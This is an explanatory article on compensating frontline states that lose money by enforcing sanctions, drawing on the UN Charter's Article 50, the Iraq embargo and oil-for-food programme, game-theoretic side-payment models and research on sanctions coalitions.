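# Compensation for frontline states bearing the costs of sanctions

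## Why the cost of sanctions falls on neighbouring states

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose on a state to make it change its conduct. They also hurt the target's trading partners, some far more than others. A country on another continent may lose a few contracts, while a country next door may lose a large export market, its cheapest source of fuel and the fees it earned on the target's pipeline. Whether the sanctions work also often depends on that neighbour's border checks. A frontline state is one whose geography or trade makes enforcement costly for it and makes the sanctions hard to enforce without its help. Compensation for frontline states is the money or other support that other governments give such a state so that it keeps enforcing the sanctions. Agreements other than trade embargoes can raise the same problem. An international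 agreement to limit AI, for instance, would depend heavily on the states that make advanced chips or host large data centres, and those states could lose income.

### Who orders sanctions and who carries them out

Most of the record concerns sanctions ordered by the UN Security Council. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Council may order measures short of armed force against a state that threatens the peace, up to a complete break in economic relations. Article 25 commits all UN members to carrying out the Council's decisions and makes no exception for states that would find it costly. Article 50 does, however, give a state with special economic problems the right to consult the Council about them. The Council first imposed sanctions in 1966, on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), according to the UN News explainer *UN sanctions*.

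The UN Security Council has no customs service, so it relies on governments to enforce its sanctions. *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)*, adopted against Iraq on 6 August 1990, required all states to bar imports from Iraq and from Kuwait, which Iraq had just occupied. States also had to stop their own people from selling anything there except medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food, and to cut off money to the Iraqi government and Iraqi businesses. The resolution applied even to states outside the UN. It also overrode contracts that firms had already signed, so an exporter in Amman with a half-finished order for Baghdad immediately lost the sale.

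In the same resolution the Council created the 661 Committee, made up of all its members, to oversee the embargo. Every sanctions regime has such a committee. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, counted fourteen regimes in late 2023 in its paper *In Hindsight* (2023). A sanctions committee collects information on how governments are applying the measures and rules on requests for an exemption, which is formal permission to carry on a trade that the sanctions otherwise forbid. Only the five permanent members have a veto in the Council itself, but all fifteen members have one in a sanctions committee, as Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) points out. Often the chair simply circulates a request, and it passes unless a member objects within a set number of days.

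A single member's objection can stop the committee from granting a neighbouring state an exemption, or from acting against one that breaks the sanctions. In 2002 Syria was buying Iraqi oil illegally while it held an elected seat on the Council, which also gave it a seat on the 661 Committee. According to a later UN-appointed investigation, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a study for members of the US Congress, Syria could block any inquiry into its own purchases.

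Disputes unrelated to neighbouring states can also stall sanctions committees. In 2026 the Council went more than half a year without appointing chairs for any of them. Russia and China do not recognise the Iran committee, while Britain, France and the United States insist on including it in the package of appointments, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in August, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The Council's rotating presidents have generally kept processing exemption requests, but they do only a chair's urgent work. In September Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have let UN experts keep monitoring the Iran sanctions, the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*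 (2026).

### The Iraq sanctions, 1990 to 2003

The Iraq case involved the most money and is the best documented, partly because investigators gained access to the Iraqi government's files after it fell. The main dates come from the Congressional Research Service and two UN histories, the Office of the Iraq Programme's *In Brief* (2003) and the United Nations' *Implementation of Oil-for-Food*.

- **August 1990.** Iraq invades Kuwait on the 2nd. The Council adopts Resolution 661 on the 6th.
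- **January to April 1991.** A coalition under the United States drives Iraq out of Kuwait. The sanctions stay. On 3 April, in Resolution 687, the Council ties the end of the oil embargo to the end of Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction.
- **August and September 1991.** The Council offers to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months to pay for civilian needs. Iraq refuses.
- **April 1995 to December 1996.** The Council raises the offer to $2 billion. Iraq accepts in May 1996, and exports under the oil-for-food programme begin in December. Buyers pay into an account that the UN controls, and the money goes mostly on food, medicine and other civilian goods.
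- **1998 and 1999.** The Council lifts the ceiling on oil sales to about $5.3 billion per six months, then abolishes it.
- **May 2002.** In Resolution 1409 the Council speeds up approval of civilian goods, leaving only a list of items with possible military uses for closer review.
- **March to November 2003.** The United States and its allies invade. The Council lifts the trade sanctions on 22 May, and the oil-for-food programme closes on 21 November.

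Iraq spent more than six years with no approved way of selling oil abroad. Its neighbours had to go without Iraqi oil or buy it in breach of the embargo. The only exception was Jordan, which declared its purchases. The 661 Committee "took note" of them without approving or condemning them.

### How a neighbour loses

The fullest account of the losses is the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1993), which Boutros Boutros-Ghali prepared after the Security Council asked how it might protect third countries from the effects of its sanctions. Drawing on the cases of Rhodesia, Iraq and Yugoslavia, the report concludes that countries that border the target or trade closely with it tend to suffer most, and that the damage grows with the strength of those links.

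Sanctions hurt neighbouring states most obviously by cutting their exports to the target country. Exporters can quickly find other buyers for some goods, but not for goods that were made to order or are too bulky to ship far. Neighbours also sell services, and a building firm halfway through a contract in the target country has to leave.

Imports can matter as much, especially when the target has been selling below the world price. Several countries bought Iraqi oil on favourable terms before 1990. Replacing that oil from elsewhere means losing the discount, which is a serious loss for a poor importer, and a country that finds no substitute loses whatever it produced with the import. Refineries designed for Iraqi crude ran below capacity, and Romania lost electricity it was due to receive from Yugoslavia.

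Sanctions can also deprive neighbouring states of money they earn or save because of their location, such as port duties, pipeline and canal fees, and rail freight charges. When the Council cut off trade with Yugoslavia in 1992, a Ukrainian shipping company on the Danube reported lower receipts, while Bulgaria and Romania reported paying more to send goods by longer routes. Landlocked Zambia faced a harder problem during the sanctions on Rhodesia, because it was supposed to boycott Rhodesia but some of its main routes to the sea ran through that country. The UN mission sent to Zambia in 1973 focused on roads, railways, ports and air links.

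Sanctions stop migrant workers from sending money home. The 1990 embargo covered occupied Kuwait as well as Iraq, so workers in both places lost wages and sometimes savings, and their home countries lost the foreign currency. Many workers then returned home needing jobs and housing. Governments disagreed about whether to count those costs as effects of the sanctions or of the war, and it isn't obvious who was right, because the workers would have fled the invasion even without sanctions.

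The last channel is debt. Iraq had borrowed from several countries against future deliveries of oil. When those countries enforced the sanctions, they could no longer accept the oil, and Iraq had no other way to repay them.

Twenty-one governments asked the Council for consultations over the Iraq embargo and estimated their combined losses at more than $30 billion, a figure they had every reason to make large. Not every state that lost trade was a frontline state. Uruguay and the Seychelles were among the twenty-one, and both may well have lost trade, but neither borders Iraq, and Uruguay was not an export route for Iraqi oil.

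### How a neighbour can undo the sanctions

In Resolution 665 the Council gave American and other naval forces the right to enforce the embargo at sea, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sanctions Against Iraq* recorded at the time. It had no comparable force on land, where it relied on Iraq's neighbours. Under the oil-for-food programme, about fifty staff of a Swiss inspection firm worked at the approved border crossings, but they checked only the goods that came in under the programme, which left the neighbouring states to check everything else.

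Estimates for March 2002 by the US Congress's audit office, collected by the Congressional Research Service, show this effect. About 30,000 to 40,000 barrels of oil a day were being smuggled out through the Persian Gulf, compared with 40,000 to 80,000 by road into Turkey and 180,000 to 250,000 by pipeline to Syria. Naval patrols do not account for all of the difference, because Iraq had moved oil from the Gulf to the Syrian route, where it had fewer middlemen to pay. Even the Gulf trade depended on a neighbour, since smugglers stayed close to the Iranian coast and paid Iran's Revolutionary Guard for protection.

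The Independent Inquiry Committee, which the UN Secretary-General set up in 2004 under the former US central banker Paul Volcker, estimated that Iraq earned $12.8 billion illicitly over the whole period. About $9.9 billion of this came through written trade agreements with three land neighbours, Jordan, Syria and Turkey. The rest came mainly from private sales and from kickbacks and surcharges inside the oil-for-food programme. The programme lawfully raised much more, $64 billion, but that money was held in an account that Saddam Hussein's government could not draw on freely. The money from the neighbours did not go into that account. Some of the illicit income paid for military supplies.

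A state under embargo has to sell cheaply to whoever will still buy, so the more strictly distant countries enforce the embargo, the more a neighbour can gain by breaking it. Syria was one of the twenty-one governments that reported losses to the Security Council in 1990 and 1991. A decade later it was buying Iraqi oil at about half the world price, refining it for use at home, and exporting its own oil at the full price.

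Neighbours can also use this position openly to bargain. In 2001 the US government proposed that the Council let civilian goods into Iraq much more freely and, in return, bring the neighbours' illicit trade under UN control. The neighbours objected that tighter border controls would harm their economies. In May 2002 the Council adopted the easier rules for civilian goods without the border controls.

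### Four forms of compensation

Governments that want a frontline state to keep enforcing sanctions can offer it a side payment, meaning anything of value that makes enforcement worthwhile for that state. They have used four kinds of side payment, and much depends on who ends up paying.

Cash compensation includes grants, cheap loans and debt relief. In the Iraq case, most of it went to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which the 1993 United Nations report already calls "front-line States". The great advantage of cash is that it leaves the embargo intact, but the donors' taxpayers have to keep paying for as long as the sanctions last.

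An exemption costs donors little or nothing, because the neighbouring state keeps earning from a trade that would otherwise be illegal. But it weakens the embargo, since the target usually earns something too. The oil-for-food programme partly worked this way for Turkey. The Security Council specified that the larger share of Iraq's permitted oil should leave by the pipeline across Turkey, and it let Iraq sell extra oil to cover the transit fees.

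With tolerated trade, the neighbouring state breaks the sanctions without permission, and the enforcing powers know but do not punish it. American law provided for penalties against countries that breached the Iraq embargo, but successive US administrations issued a waiver every year to exempt Jordan and Turkey. Here too, the target gets the money, and no UN account keeps it from the people the sanctions are aimed at. Such tolerance could be compensation or simply a failure to enforce. For Jordan, compensation seems the better reading, because the members of the 661 Committee judged that its economy depended on cheap Iraqi oil and wanted to keep its support for the rest of the sanctions. They also wanted its help in the Middle East peace process, so compensation was not their only motive.

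Countries can be compensated in kind, with replacement supplies or new export markets. The Soviet Union sent extra oil to India and Bulgaria to replace the Iraqi oil they could no longer buy. Jean Ripert, the UN envoy who assessed Jordan's losses in October 1990, called for other countries to open new markets to Jordan's exports. Such compensation works only if another country has goods to spare, or is willing to accept more imports, at about the time the sanctions begin.

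A state can receive several of these at once. In 1991 Jordan received grants and loans from Western donors as well as discounted oil from Iraq.

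## When a payment keeps a state enforcing

A government that enforces sanctions against a neighboring country gives up trade every year, and it will keep enforcing them only while it expects to gain more from doing so than from not enforcing. This inequality is called the participation condition. Donors can use it to calculate the side payment a state needs, and it shows why they may have to promise more than the state is losing.

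### The participation condition

In a given year, enforcing the sanctions costs a state L, which covers lost exports, fees and discounts. The state gains B, the part of its benefit from the sanctions that depends on its own enforcement, such as a weaker enemy on its border. If the sanctions would work just as well without it, B is zero, because the state enjoys the result either way. Donors also promise a payment, T, but the state expects only a share r of it to arrive, so the promise is worth rT. Enforcing therefore leaves the state with B + rT − L.

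If the state stops enforcing, it keeps its trade and gets no payment. But there is a chance, q, that another government punishes the breach with a penalty worth F, perhaps by cutting aid that it was already giving before the sanctions. On average the state expects to lose qF. Enforcing is at least as good as not enforcing when B + rT − L is at least −qF, which rearranges to:

B + rT + qF ≥ L

To find the smallest promise that is enough, subtract B and qF from both sides and divide by r:

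T = (L − B − qF) / r

If B and qF already cover L, the formula gives zero or less, and the state will enforce without any payment.

Suppose, using invented figures, that enforcing sanctions costs a state $1.5 billion a year and brings it $0.2 billion in benefits. If it broke the sanctions, it would face a 10 per cent chance of a $3 billion penalty, an expected loss of $0.3 billion. Enforcing therefore leaves the state $1.0 billion worse off than breaking the sanctions. If it expects to receive 53 cents of each promised dollar, donors have to promise about $1.9 billion ($1.0 billion divided by 0.53) to make up the difference. This is more than the full $1.5 billion cost of enforcement, even though the benefits and the expected penalty already offset a third of that cost. If the state trusted the donors completely, a promise of $1.0 billion would be enough. If it still expected 53 cents per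 dollar but no penalty, they would need to promise about $2.5 billion.

Distrust costs donors the most when they intend to pay in full. Donors who deliver only 53 cents on the dollar promise $1.9 billion and spend $1.0 billion. Donors who intend to deliver everything, but whom the state does not believe, have to make the same promise and spend the full $1.9 billion.

B can also be negative, because some neighbours would rather the sanctions failed. Pei-Yu Wei, in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* (2023), models a lead state that wants a partner to join its sanctions and can offer it money, a softer policy, or both. If the partner refuses, the lead state goes ahead alone. When the lead state does not soften its policy, the smallest payment the partner will accept equals its cost of enforcing minus a benefit. That benefit is how much the partner's joining raises the chance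 of success, multiplied by how much more it would like success than the status quo. A partner that prefers the status quo therefore wants more than its costs. Because a frontline state's participation changes the chance of success so much, its preference has a large effect on the payment. It may need little money if it supports the sanctions and a great deal if it opposes them.

Exporters and hauliers bear the loss, while the payment usually goes to the finance ministry. The formula ignores this difference because it treats the government as having a single set of accounts. According to Daniel Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), pressure to drop sanctions starts in the industries that trade with the target and grows as they ally with other exporters and with opponents of the lead state. A government that can't stop smuggling has a further reason to legalise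 the trade. So a payment that balances the treasury's books may still fail politically if none of it reaches the exporters and hauliers.

Experimental evidence also suggests that T is only a minimum. In *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, a laboratory study, theory predicted that players would accept binding offers even when the terms strongly favoured the other side, but about 30 per cent of responders rejected them. Laboratory volunteers are very different from a cabinet, but governments also have to defend a deal in public, which may be hard if the payment only just covers the loss.

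The payment makes sense for donors only if the state's enforcement is worth more to them than the payment itself. Enforcement can be worth a lot. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), the political scientist Bryan Early argued that sanctions rarely succeed when other countries give the target substantial trade or aid.

*The value of coalitions*, published in Economic Policy, describes a simulation in which the coalition against Russia caused 57.8 per cent of the economic loss that a coalition of every country could have caused, and the coalition against Iran caused 38.9 per cent. But the Russia coalition caused only 16.3 per cent of the loss that a complete embargo would have caused. Donors considering paying another state to join should probably first ask how much more they could achieve by cutting their own trade.

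### What changes when the choice comes round every year

Sanctions can last for many years, as they did against Iraq, and the participation condition has to hold every year. Money the state received last year does not affect this year's decision. Suppose the payments in the illustration stop after twelve months but the losses continue. By enforcing, the state then gains $0.5 billion in benefits and avoided expected penalties but loses $1.5 billion, so it does better by reopening the border.

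Paying a large sum in advance removes a state's doubts about whether it will be paid, but the state keeps the money even if it later stops enforcing. Instalments give it a continuing reason to enforce, though they leave it unsure whether the next one will come. Ethan Kapstein, who reviewed the research in *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025), favours thinking of side payments as a flow for this reason. He expects the payments to be small because donors have to sustain them, according to *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, Princeton SPIA's summary of the article. In his account, both sides are more likely to keep to the terms when the payment is a small economic and political burden on the donor. This is a problem for frontline states, which tend to need large payments for a long time.

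No court can make a new president or parliament honour a predecessor's promise of aid, and the emergency that made the aid popular will have faded by then. Even if the chance of renewal is 80 per cent each year, a payment three renewals away has only about a 51 per cent chance of arriving, assuming that payments never resume once they lapse. Kapstein's example of broken promises is climate finance, where industrial countries have paid poorer ones billions of dollars less than they committed to.

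The loss also changes over time. Exporters may find new customers, which lowers L, but the target can raise it again by offering better terms to anyone who will trade. Drezner describes this happening quickly during the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo in January 1980, the other main exporters, including Argentina, Canada and Australia, pledged to limit their own sales. Within days the Soviet government offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina's agriculture minister said the country would not take part, and in April it signed a five-year grain deal. Australia and then Canada also increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, lifted it three months after he took office.

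To hold Argentina to its pledge, the United States would have had to outbid a buyer that could keep raising its offer. Iraq created the same difficulty two decades later by selling oil to Syria at half price. A payment fixed at the start of the sanctions can become too small even if the donors pay it in full.

Donors also have to find out the state's loss, L, and the state asking for money knows the most about it. In the illustration, a state that persuades donors its loss is $2.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion raises the necessary promise from about $1.9 billion to about $3.8 billion. Each exaggerated dollar of loss adds almost two dollars to the promise because donors also have to make up for the state's distrust.

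When donors can't check claims, discounting all of them encourages the exaggeration donors are trying to correct. If donors assume that states report twice their actual losses, they will treat an honest claim of $1.5 billion as $0.75 billion and promise about $0.5 billion. The honest state expects to receive half of that and stops enforcing, while a state that did double its figures gets roughly what it needs.

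A state can also demand payment for something it would have done anyway. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the others' dependence on it to get better terms. Suppose the state's enforcement is worth $4 billion a year to the donors, and the state needs $1 billion to break even. Any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off, so the formula gives the lowest payment the state would accept, and bargaining decides how much more it gets. A state that needs nothing can still threaten to reopen its border, and the threat will work if donors cannot tell that it is bluffing. Drezner, drawing on James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), notes that governments hold out longer for good terms when they expect a bargain to last. A neighbour that expects ten years of sanctions therefore has more reason to haggle at the start than one that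 expects six months.

The best evidence that governments behave this way comes from military coalitions. In *Buying Allies* (2019), Marina Henke used interviews and hundreds of declassified documents to trace payments to countries that sent troops to wars from Korea to Afghanistan. She found that three kinds of state were most likely to receive money or political favours: those that could not afford to take part, those that the organisers considered critical, and opportunists that saw a chance to bargain. A frontline state asked to enforce sanctions could easily be all three at once. It may be unable to afford enforcement and still ask for more than enforcement costs.

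### What research on side payments has found

The effect of side payments on sanctions is hard to measure because governments usually arrange the payments in private, though some have become known. Wei describes how the United States offered debt forgiveness and other incentives to Security Council members in 1990 to win their votes against Iraq, and encouraged Saudi Arabia to give the Soviet Union $1 billion in aid. But nobody has a full list of such deals, so statistical studies have mostly measured things that should accompany them.

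The standard work is Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which combines game theory, statistics and case studies. It argues that a lead state often has to threaten or pay other states to get them to join its sanctions, and that they must believe its threats and promises. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), an article by Martin, tested this on ninety-nine sanctions cases since 1945 and found more cooperation where the lead state had chosen measures that were costly to itself. Martin argues that a government would suffer politically for going back on its word if it had already made a public sacrifice or acted through an international institution. Such a government raises r in the participation condition because others believe more of what it promises, so it does not need to promise more money.

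The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Lead states may choose costly measures when the cause is already popular abroad, in which case others would have joined anyway. Martin also notes that sanctions may never happen if nobody takes the lead, and the data omit those failures. Her estimates of how many countries will cooperate in a given case are very imprecise.

Martin's case studies show the payments in more detail, but they can be interpreted in more than one way. Ireland joined the European Community's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982, and Martin attributes much of that decision to the Community as an institution. A reviewer of the book, in *Coercive Cooperation* (2011), objected that Ireland had little trade to lose and large farm subsidies to protect. On that reading, Ireland joined because its L was small and it feared losing money. Ireland refused to go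 along when its partners extended the sanctions, so neither the institution nor the subsidies kept it enforcing for long.

Britain, which had asked for the sanctions, may have made a concession on another issue in return. UK Parliament's *European Community* records a motion in which the Foreign Secretary, Francis Pym, asked the Commons to welcome the extension of the sanctions. He also asked it to regret that the Community had set aside its customary procedures at a meeting of agriculture ministers on 18 May, during a dispute over farm prices. The timing suggests a trade between the two issues, but the motion does not prove it.

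Drezner asked whether wider cooperation makes the target give in. He used 110 cases from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott's data set for 1914 to 1990, which Martin also used. More than half involved no cooperation, and only ten involved a significant amount. Without the support of an international organisation, each step up a four-step scale of cooperation lowered the target's concessions (coefficient −0.59). With that support, the coefficient was 0.92 higher, making the overall effect positive, at about 0.32. Both the negative effect and the difference were statistically significant. When Drezner measured success instead of the size of the concessions, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

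Targets facing significant cooperation lost similar shares of national income, 3.3 per cent without an organisation behind the sanctions and 3.7 per cent with one, so smuggling does not seem to explain this result. Drezner concludes that targets wait out informal coalitions because they expect some members to give up. If he is right, donors have to convince the target as well as the neighbour that the payments will continue. If Iraq's government expects aid to Jordan to run out next year, for example, it has a reason to hold out until then.

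Drezner's data can't separate the effect of payments from the effect of the other support that international organisations provide, so his result isn't good evidence that payments work. He says these organisations can channel side payments to wavering states, and gives Jordan and Turkey as examples. But they also reassure members that the others are still enforcing, and help leaders resist pressure at home. In the dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents. A UN mandate would have helped with that problem at no cost to donors.

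Wei more recently tested whom lead states try to recruit, using 533 cases of threatened or imposed trade sanctions between 1962 and 2000. For each case she identified the best available partner, either the country whose UN voting record was closest to the lead state's or the one that would add most to its trade leverage. Lead states were more likely to form a coalition when the best partner shared their views, and when it added more leverage. She then examined the 173 cases in which coalitions had formed. Similar views still predicted which countries were members, but leverage no longer did once she accounted for military strength and democracy.

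Wei suggests that lead states may care more about keeping the cost of a coalition down than about adding strength to it. This would be a poor way to choose partners for an embargo, because which states matter most depends on geography. If lead states do choose this way, data on past coalitions would also include relatively few of the difficult, expensive partners whose response to payment is most uncertain. Neither Wei nor Drezner had a measure of the payments themselves, so a donor cannot learn from either study how much enforcement a given sum will buy.

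### Threats instead of payments

Expected payments and expected penalties both count toward the participation condition. Each extra dollar of expected penalty reduces the necessary promise by 1/r dollars, or $1.89 in the illustration. A threat that works also takes little to maintain because nobody has to carry it out, whereas a payment that works must be made again every year. Threats also give states less reason to exaggerate their losses. For these reasons, a lead state might do better to focus on making punishment likely.

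Evidence suggests that threats against countries that depend on aid are effective. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a statistical study of American policy, found that the more aid a country received from the United States, the more likely it was to give in to American threats of sanctions. The effect was stronger when the threat was specifically to cut aid. Portela (2026) found that wealth helps authoritarian governments resist economic sanctions but not the suspension of aid. A country can often replace a lost trading partner but can rarely replace a donor.

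Threats have also worked on richer countries. In 1996 the United States passed a law to penalise foreign firms that invested in Iran's energy industry. According to Drezner, the law helped keep foreign capital out of Iran despite protests from the European Union and Japan, but it did not change Iran's foreign policy.

A government that threatens to punish a state for breaching sanctions must still want to do so after the breach. By then the sanctions have already been damaged, and punishing the offender means a second quarrel, often with a friend. Drezner concludes that this makes a threat to punish defectors with further sanctions hard to believe, and that only inducements can reduce a state's temptation to defect. In 1982 the Reagan administration threatened its European allies with a trade war to make them join sanctions over martial law in Poland. Martin points out that American firms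 were lobbying against the existing measures and members of Congress had introduced bills to end them, so harsher measures had little prospect of support.

Wei makes a similar point about secondary sanctions, which are penalties on outsiders who keep trading with the target. Threatening them burdens the lead state, imposing them burdens it more, and failing to impose them harms its reputation. The difficulty may be greatest with allies. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a study in which a sanctioning state's close allies were more likely than other countries to help the target evade the sanctions. Perhaps they already traded more, or did not expect punishment. The yearly American waivers for Jordan and Turkey would have given those two governments good reason not to expect it.

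The studies of aid may also apply less well here, because they concern countries that were themselves the targets of pressure. A frontline state has usually done nothing to provoke the lead state, and it is already losing money on the lead state's behalf. Cutting its aid would make enforcement harder to afford, and if its government fell, the next one might not enforce the sanctions. So the penalty F may be large on paper while q, the chance that anyone imposes it, stays close to zero.

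Threats and payments have much the same effect in the formal models. Martin notes that her threat game has similar equilibria if the lead state offers payments instead, and Wei says her results would not change if she modeled the incentives as punishments. In both models, the outcome depends on whether the other state believes the lead state. This seems to me a reason to doubt any general claim that threats are more effective than payments, or the reverse.

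## Article 50 and the right to consult the Security Council

Article 50 is the only article in the UN Charter for states that lose money by enforcing the Security Council's sanctions. Any state with "special economic problems arising from the carrying out of those measures", whether or not it belongs to the UN, "shall have the right to consult the Security Council with regard to a solution". Governments have disagreed for decades about whether this entitles the state to compensation or only to consultation. The answer affects enforcement, because a neighbouring state guaranteed only a consultation cannot know whether it will be compensated.

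### A right to talk or a right to money

Read by itself, Article 50 gives affected states a right to be heard but does not mention money, and Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions whatever the cost. Several governments took this view when Boutros Boutros-Ghali consulted them for the United Nations report *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council* (1993), arguing that a state earns no right to compensation by meeting an existing obligation. On this reading, the Council must listen but need not act. This is still a stronger right than Article 31 provides, since that article lets a UN member without a seat on the Council join a discussion only if the Council considers that its interests are specially affected.

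Governments that want more rely on Article 49, which requires UN members to "join in affording mutual assistance" as they carry out the Council's measures. They argue that if enforcement is a joint effort, members should share the cost, and that Article 50 lets a state ask for help with it. In February 1992 a group of 33 governments made this case to the Special Committee on the Charter, a General Assembly body that examines proposals for strengthening the UN. The wording of Article 49 doesn't settle the matter, because mutual assistance could mean money, but it could equally mean lending customs officers or sharing intelligence about smugglers. The article also has no rule for who would pay or how much.

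The 33 governments also pointed to a precedent from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In Article 16(3) of the League's Covenant, members agreed to support one another economically during sanctions "in order to minimise the loss and inconvenience" that the sanctions caused. They imposed such sanctions only once, after Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Members banned loans to Italy, imports from it and some exports to it, though not oil. They also agreed to try to buy more from countries that had lost their Italian customers. The scheme had no common fund, so each government decided for itself what to buy. Yugoslavia, which had relied heavily on the Italian market, won trade concessions that made up for only part of its loss. The League dropped the sanctions in July 1936, eight months after they took effect, because Italy had conquered Ethiopia.

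The League Covenant supports both sides of the argument over compensation. *The Role of Article 50 of the UN Charter* (Carver and Hulsmann, 2000) notes that the Security Council's power to order sanctions draws on Article 16 of the Covenant. The Charter's drafters therefore knew the League's rules, including the one on sharing losses. But they left out the promise to minimise losses. They kept a general duty of mutual assistance and gave states with losses a right to consult the Council, which suggests that they wanted a weaker commitment.

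The International Court of Justice briefly discussed Article 50 in its 1962 advisory opinion *Certain Expenses*. The General Assembly had asked whether UN members had to pay for peacekeeping forces in the Congo and the Middle East, which some refused to do. One argument for refusing was that the Charter expected the Council to settle the costs of military action in advance, in agreements with the states that supplied the forces. The Court answered that nobody can foresee every cost of enforcement, and it used Article 50 as an example. In the Court's view, the Council "might determine that the overburdened State was entitled to some financial assistance". The United Nations' *Article 50*, an entry in its record of practice under the Charter, reproduces the passage. If the UN itself provided the money, the payment would be one of its expenses, which the Assembly divides among the members under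 Article 17 and which they have to pay.

So the Court saw no legal obstacle to compensating a frontline state out of compulsory contributions. But this was a side remark in a non-binding opinion, and the Court wrote only that the Council might do this. The Council did not use the power in any of the cases from 1966 to 1993 that Boutros-Ghali reviewed.

### Claims before 1990

The first claims came from the sanctions on Rhodesia. In February 1967 Portugal, which still ruled Mozambique, asked the Council to agree on how to pay "the compensation to which the province of Mozambique has a right". It put the losses of Mozambique's ports at £10 million by the end of 1966, according to Carver and Hulsmann. Malawi wrote twelve days after Portugal and offered only to consult. The Council acted on neither request.

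The Council did more for Rhodesia's other neighbours. In 1968 it asked UN members to help Zambia, whose government had described its difficulties without invoking Article 50. Mozambique, by then independent, sent a telegram under Article 50 on 10 March 1976, and within a week the Council had appealed to all states to help it. The difference seems to have been political, since many governments suspected Portugal of helping Rhodesia evade the sanctions, while Zambia and the new government of Mozambique were enforcing them at obvious cost.

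### How a claim moved in 1990

Nobody had planned for claims when the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, and Resolution 661 does not mention Article 50. Jordan applied under it within two weeks, five more states had applied by the end of the third week, and 21 states eventually did.

Bulgaria's claim is typical. Its government wrote to the Council on 21 August, fifteen days after the sanctions began. The next day the Council's members asked the 661 Committee to take on such requests, and Bulgaria soon put its case to the committee in person. On 24 September, in Resolution 669, the Council formally gave the committee the task of examining requests and recommending action. In October the committee set up a working group, which read each country's written case, heard its representatives and looked at information from the UN's economic staff. The group acknowledged from the outset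 that it lacked the resources and expertise to analyse each case closely.

The working group finished Bulgaria's case first. It drafted a decision, which the committee adopted, and in December the committee's chair sent it to the President of the Council, who forwarded it to the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. On 23 January 1991, when Bulgaria had been losing trade for five months, Pérez de Cuéllar wrote to the foreign ministers of all states and the heads of UN agencies and development banks to support the committee's request for aid.

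The committee gave much the same response to each of the twenty countries that went through the working group. It recognised the country's need for help, listed its main losses, asked all states for immediate assistance and invited UN agencies and lenders to review their programmes. Boutros-Ghali later complained that the UN's varied ways of assessing needs had produced "only general exhortations to the donor community". Jordan, whose case the committee treated as unique, got a faster answer and a visit from a UN envoy.

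A claimant could also ask for permission to trade instead of asking for aid. The committee refused Romania's request to resume importing Iraqi oil but let Jordan continue importing it. Carver and Hulsmann found no clear reason for the difference. Jordan depended on Iraq much more heavily, but the committee had published no test that Romania could have used to judge in advance how much dependence was enough.

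The Council was hardly quicker to act on claims the next time. It recalled the right to consult in the May 1992 resolution that cut off trade with Yugoslavia, but its members did not ask a sanctions committee to examine the claims until April 1993. The committee made its first recommendations that July.

### What the 21 claimants received

On 22 March 1991, three days after the committee sent its last batch of recommendations, all 21 states complained in a joint memorandum to the Council that the appeals "have not evoked responses commensurate with the urgent needs of the affected countries". They wanted donors to provide additional money and the Council to look again for quick and effective solutions.

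The Council's members asked Pérez de Cuéllar for a briefing, and he reported to them twice in April. By then twenty governments had told him what aid they were giving. The claimants had complained that appeals were not working, but on 29 April the President of the Council issued a statement on its behalf making another, "a solemn appeal" to states and financial institutions to respond to the committee's recommendations.

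The claimants had an interest in calling the response inadequate, but others agreed. In July 1991 the President of the UN's Economic and Social Council concluded that aid had bypassed the traditional channels and often fallen short of what the affected countries needed.

The size of the shortfall is impossible to calculate. The figure of more than $30 billion was the claimants' own estimate, and the aid is no easier to measure. Boutros-Ghali found that donors' reports did not separate help with sanctions losses from other aid, and that in many cases the assistance belonged to existing programmes, so some of the money donors reported was not new.

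Egypt, Jordan and Turkey received most of the aid, but only Jordan was among the 21 states that invoked Article 50. Many of the other claimants received much less. The procedure may still have helped some of them, because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent more to several claimants during the crisis. But these lenders were also responding to the rise in oil prices, and they helped countries that had made no claim.

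The UN's appeal on behalf of six countries with claims over Yugoslavia drew even fewer replies. Eleven governments had answered by November 1993, and four of them said they could not afford to help. Ecuador, Hungary and Turkey used their replies to describe their own losses, and Hungary was one of the six countries the appeal was meant to help.

### Proposals for a fund

Disappointment over Iraq started a long argument about how to replace appeals with something more dependable. The 33 governments that spoke up in February 1992 wanted an automatic mechanism, though their representative left open who would pay for it. That June, in *An Agenda for Peace*, Boutros-Ghali urged the Council to work with the financial institutions on ways to protect states from the side effects of sanctions. He called this a matter of equity and a means of encouraging states to cooperate, which is also the argument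 for a side payment.

The Special Committee received two proposals for a fund in March 1993. Nineteen governments jointly proposed that the General Assembly establish one under guidelines approved by both the Assembly and the Security Council. India and Nepal wanted the Council to create a separate trust fund in each sanctions resolution and run the fund itself. Both proposals would have combined voluntary contributions with assessed contributions, which every UN member must pay.

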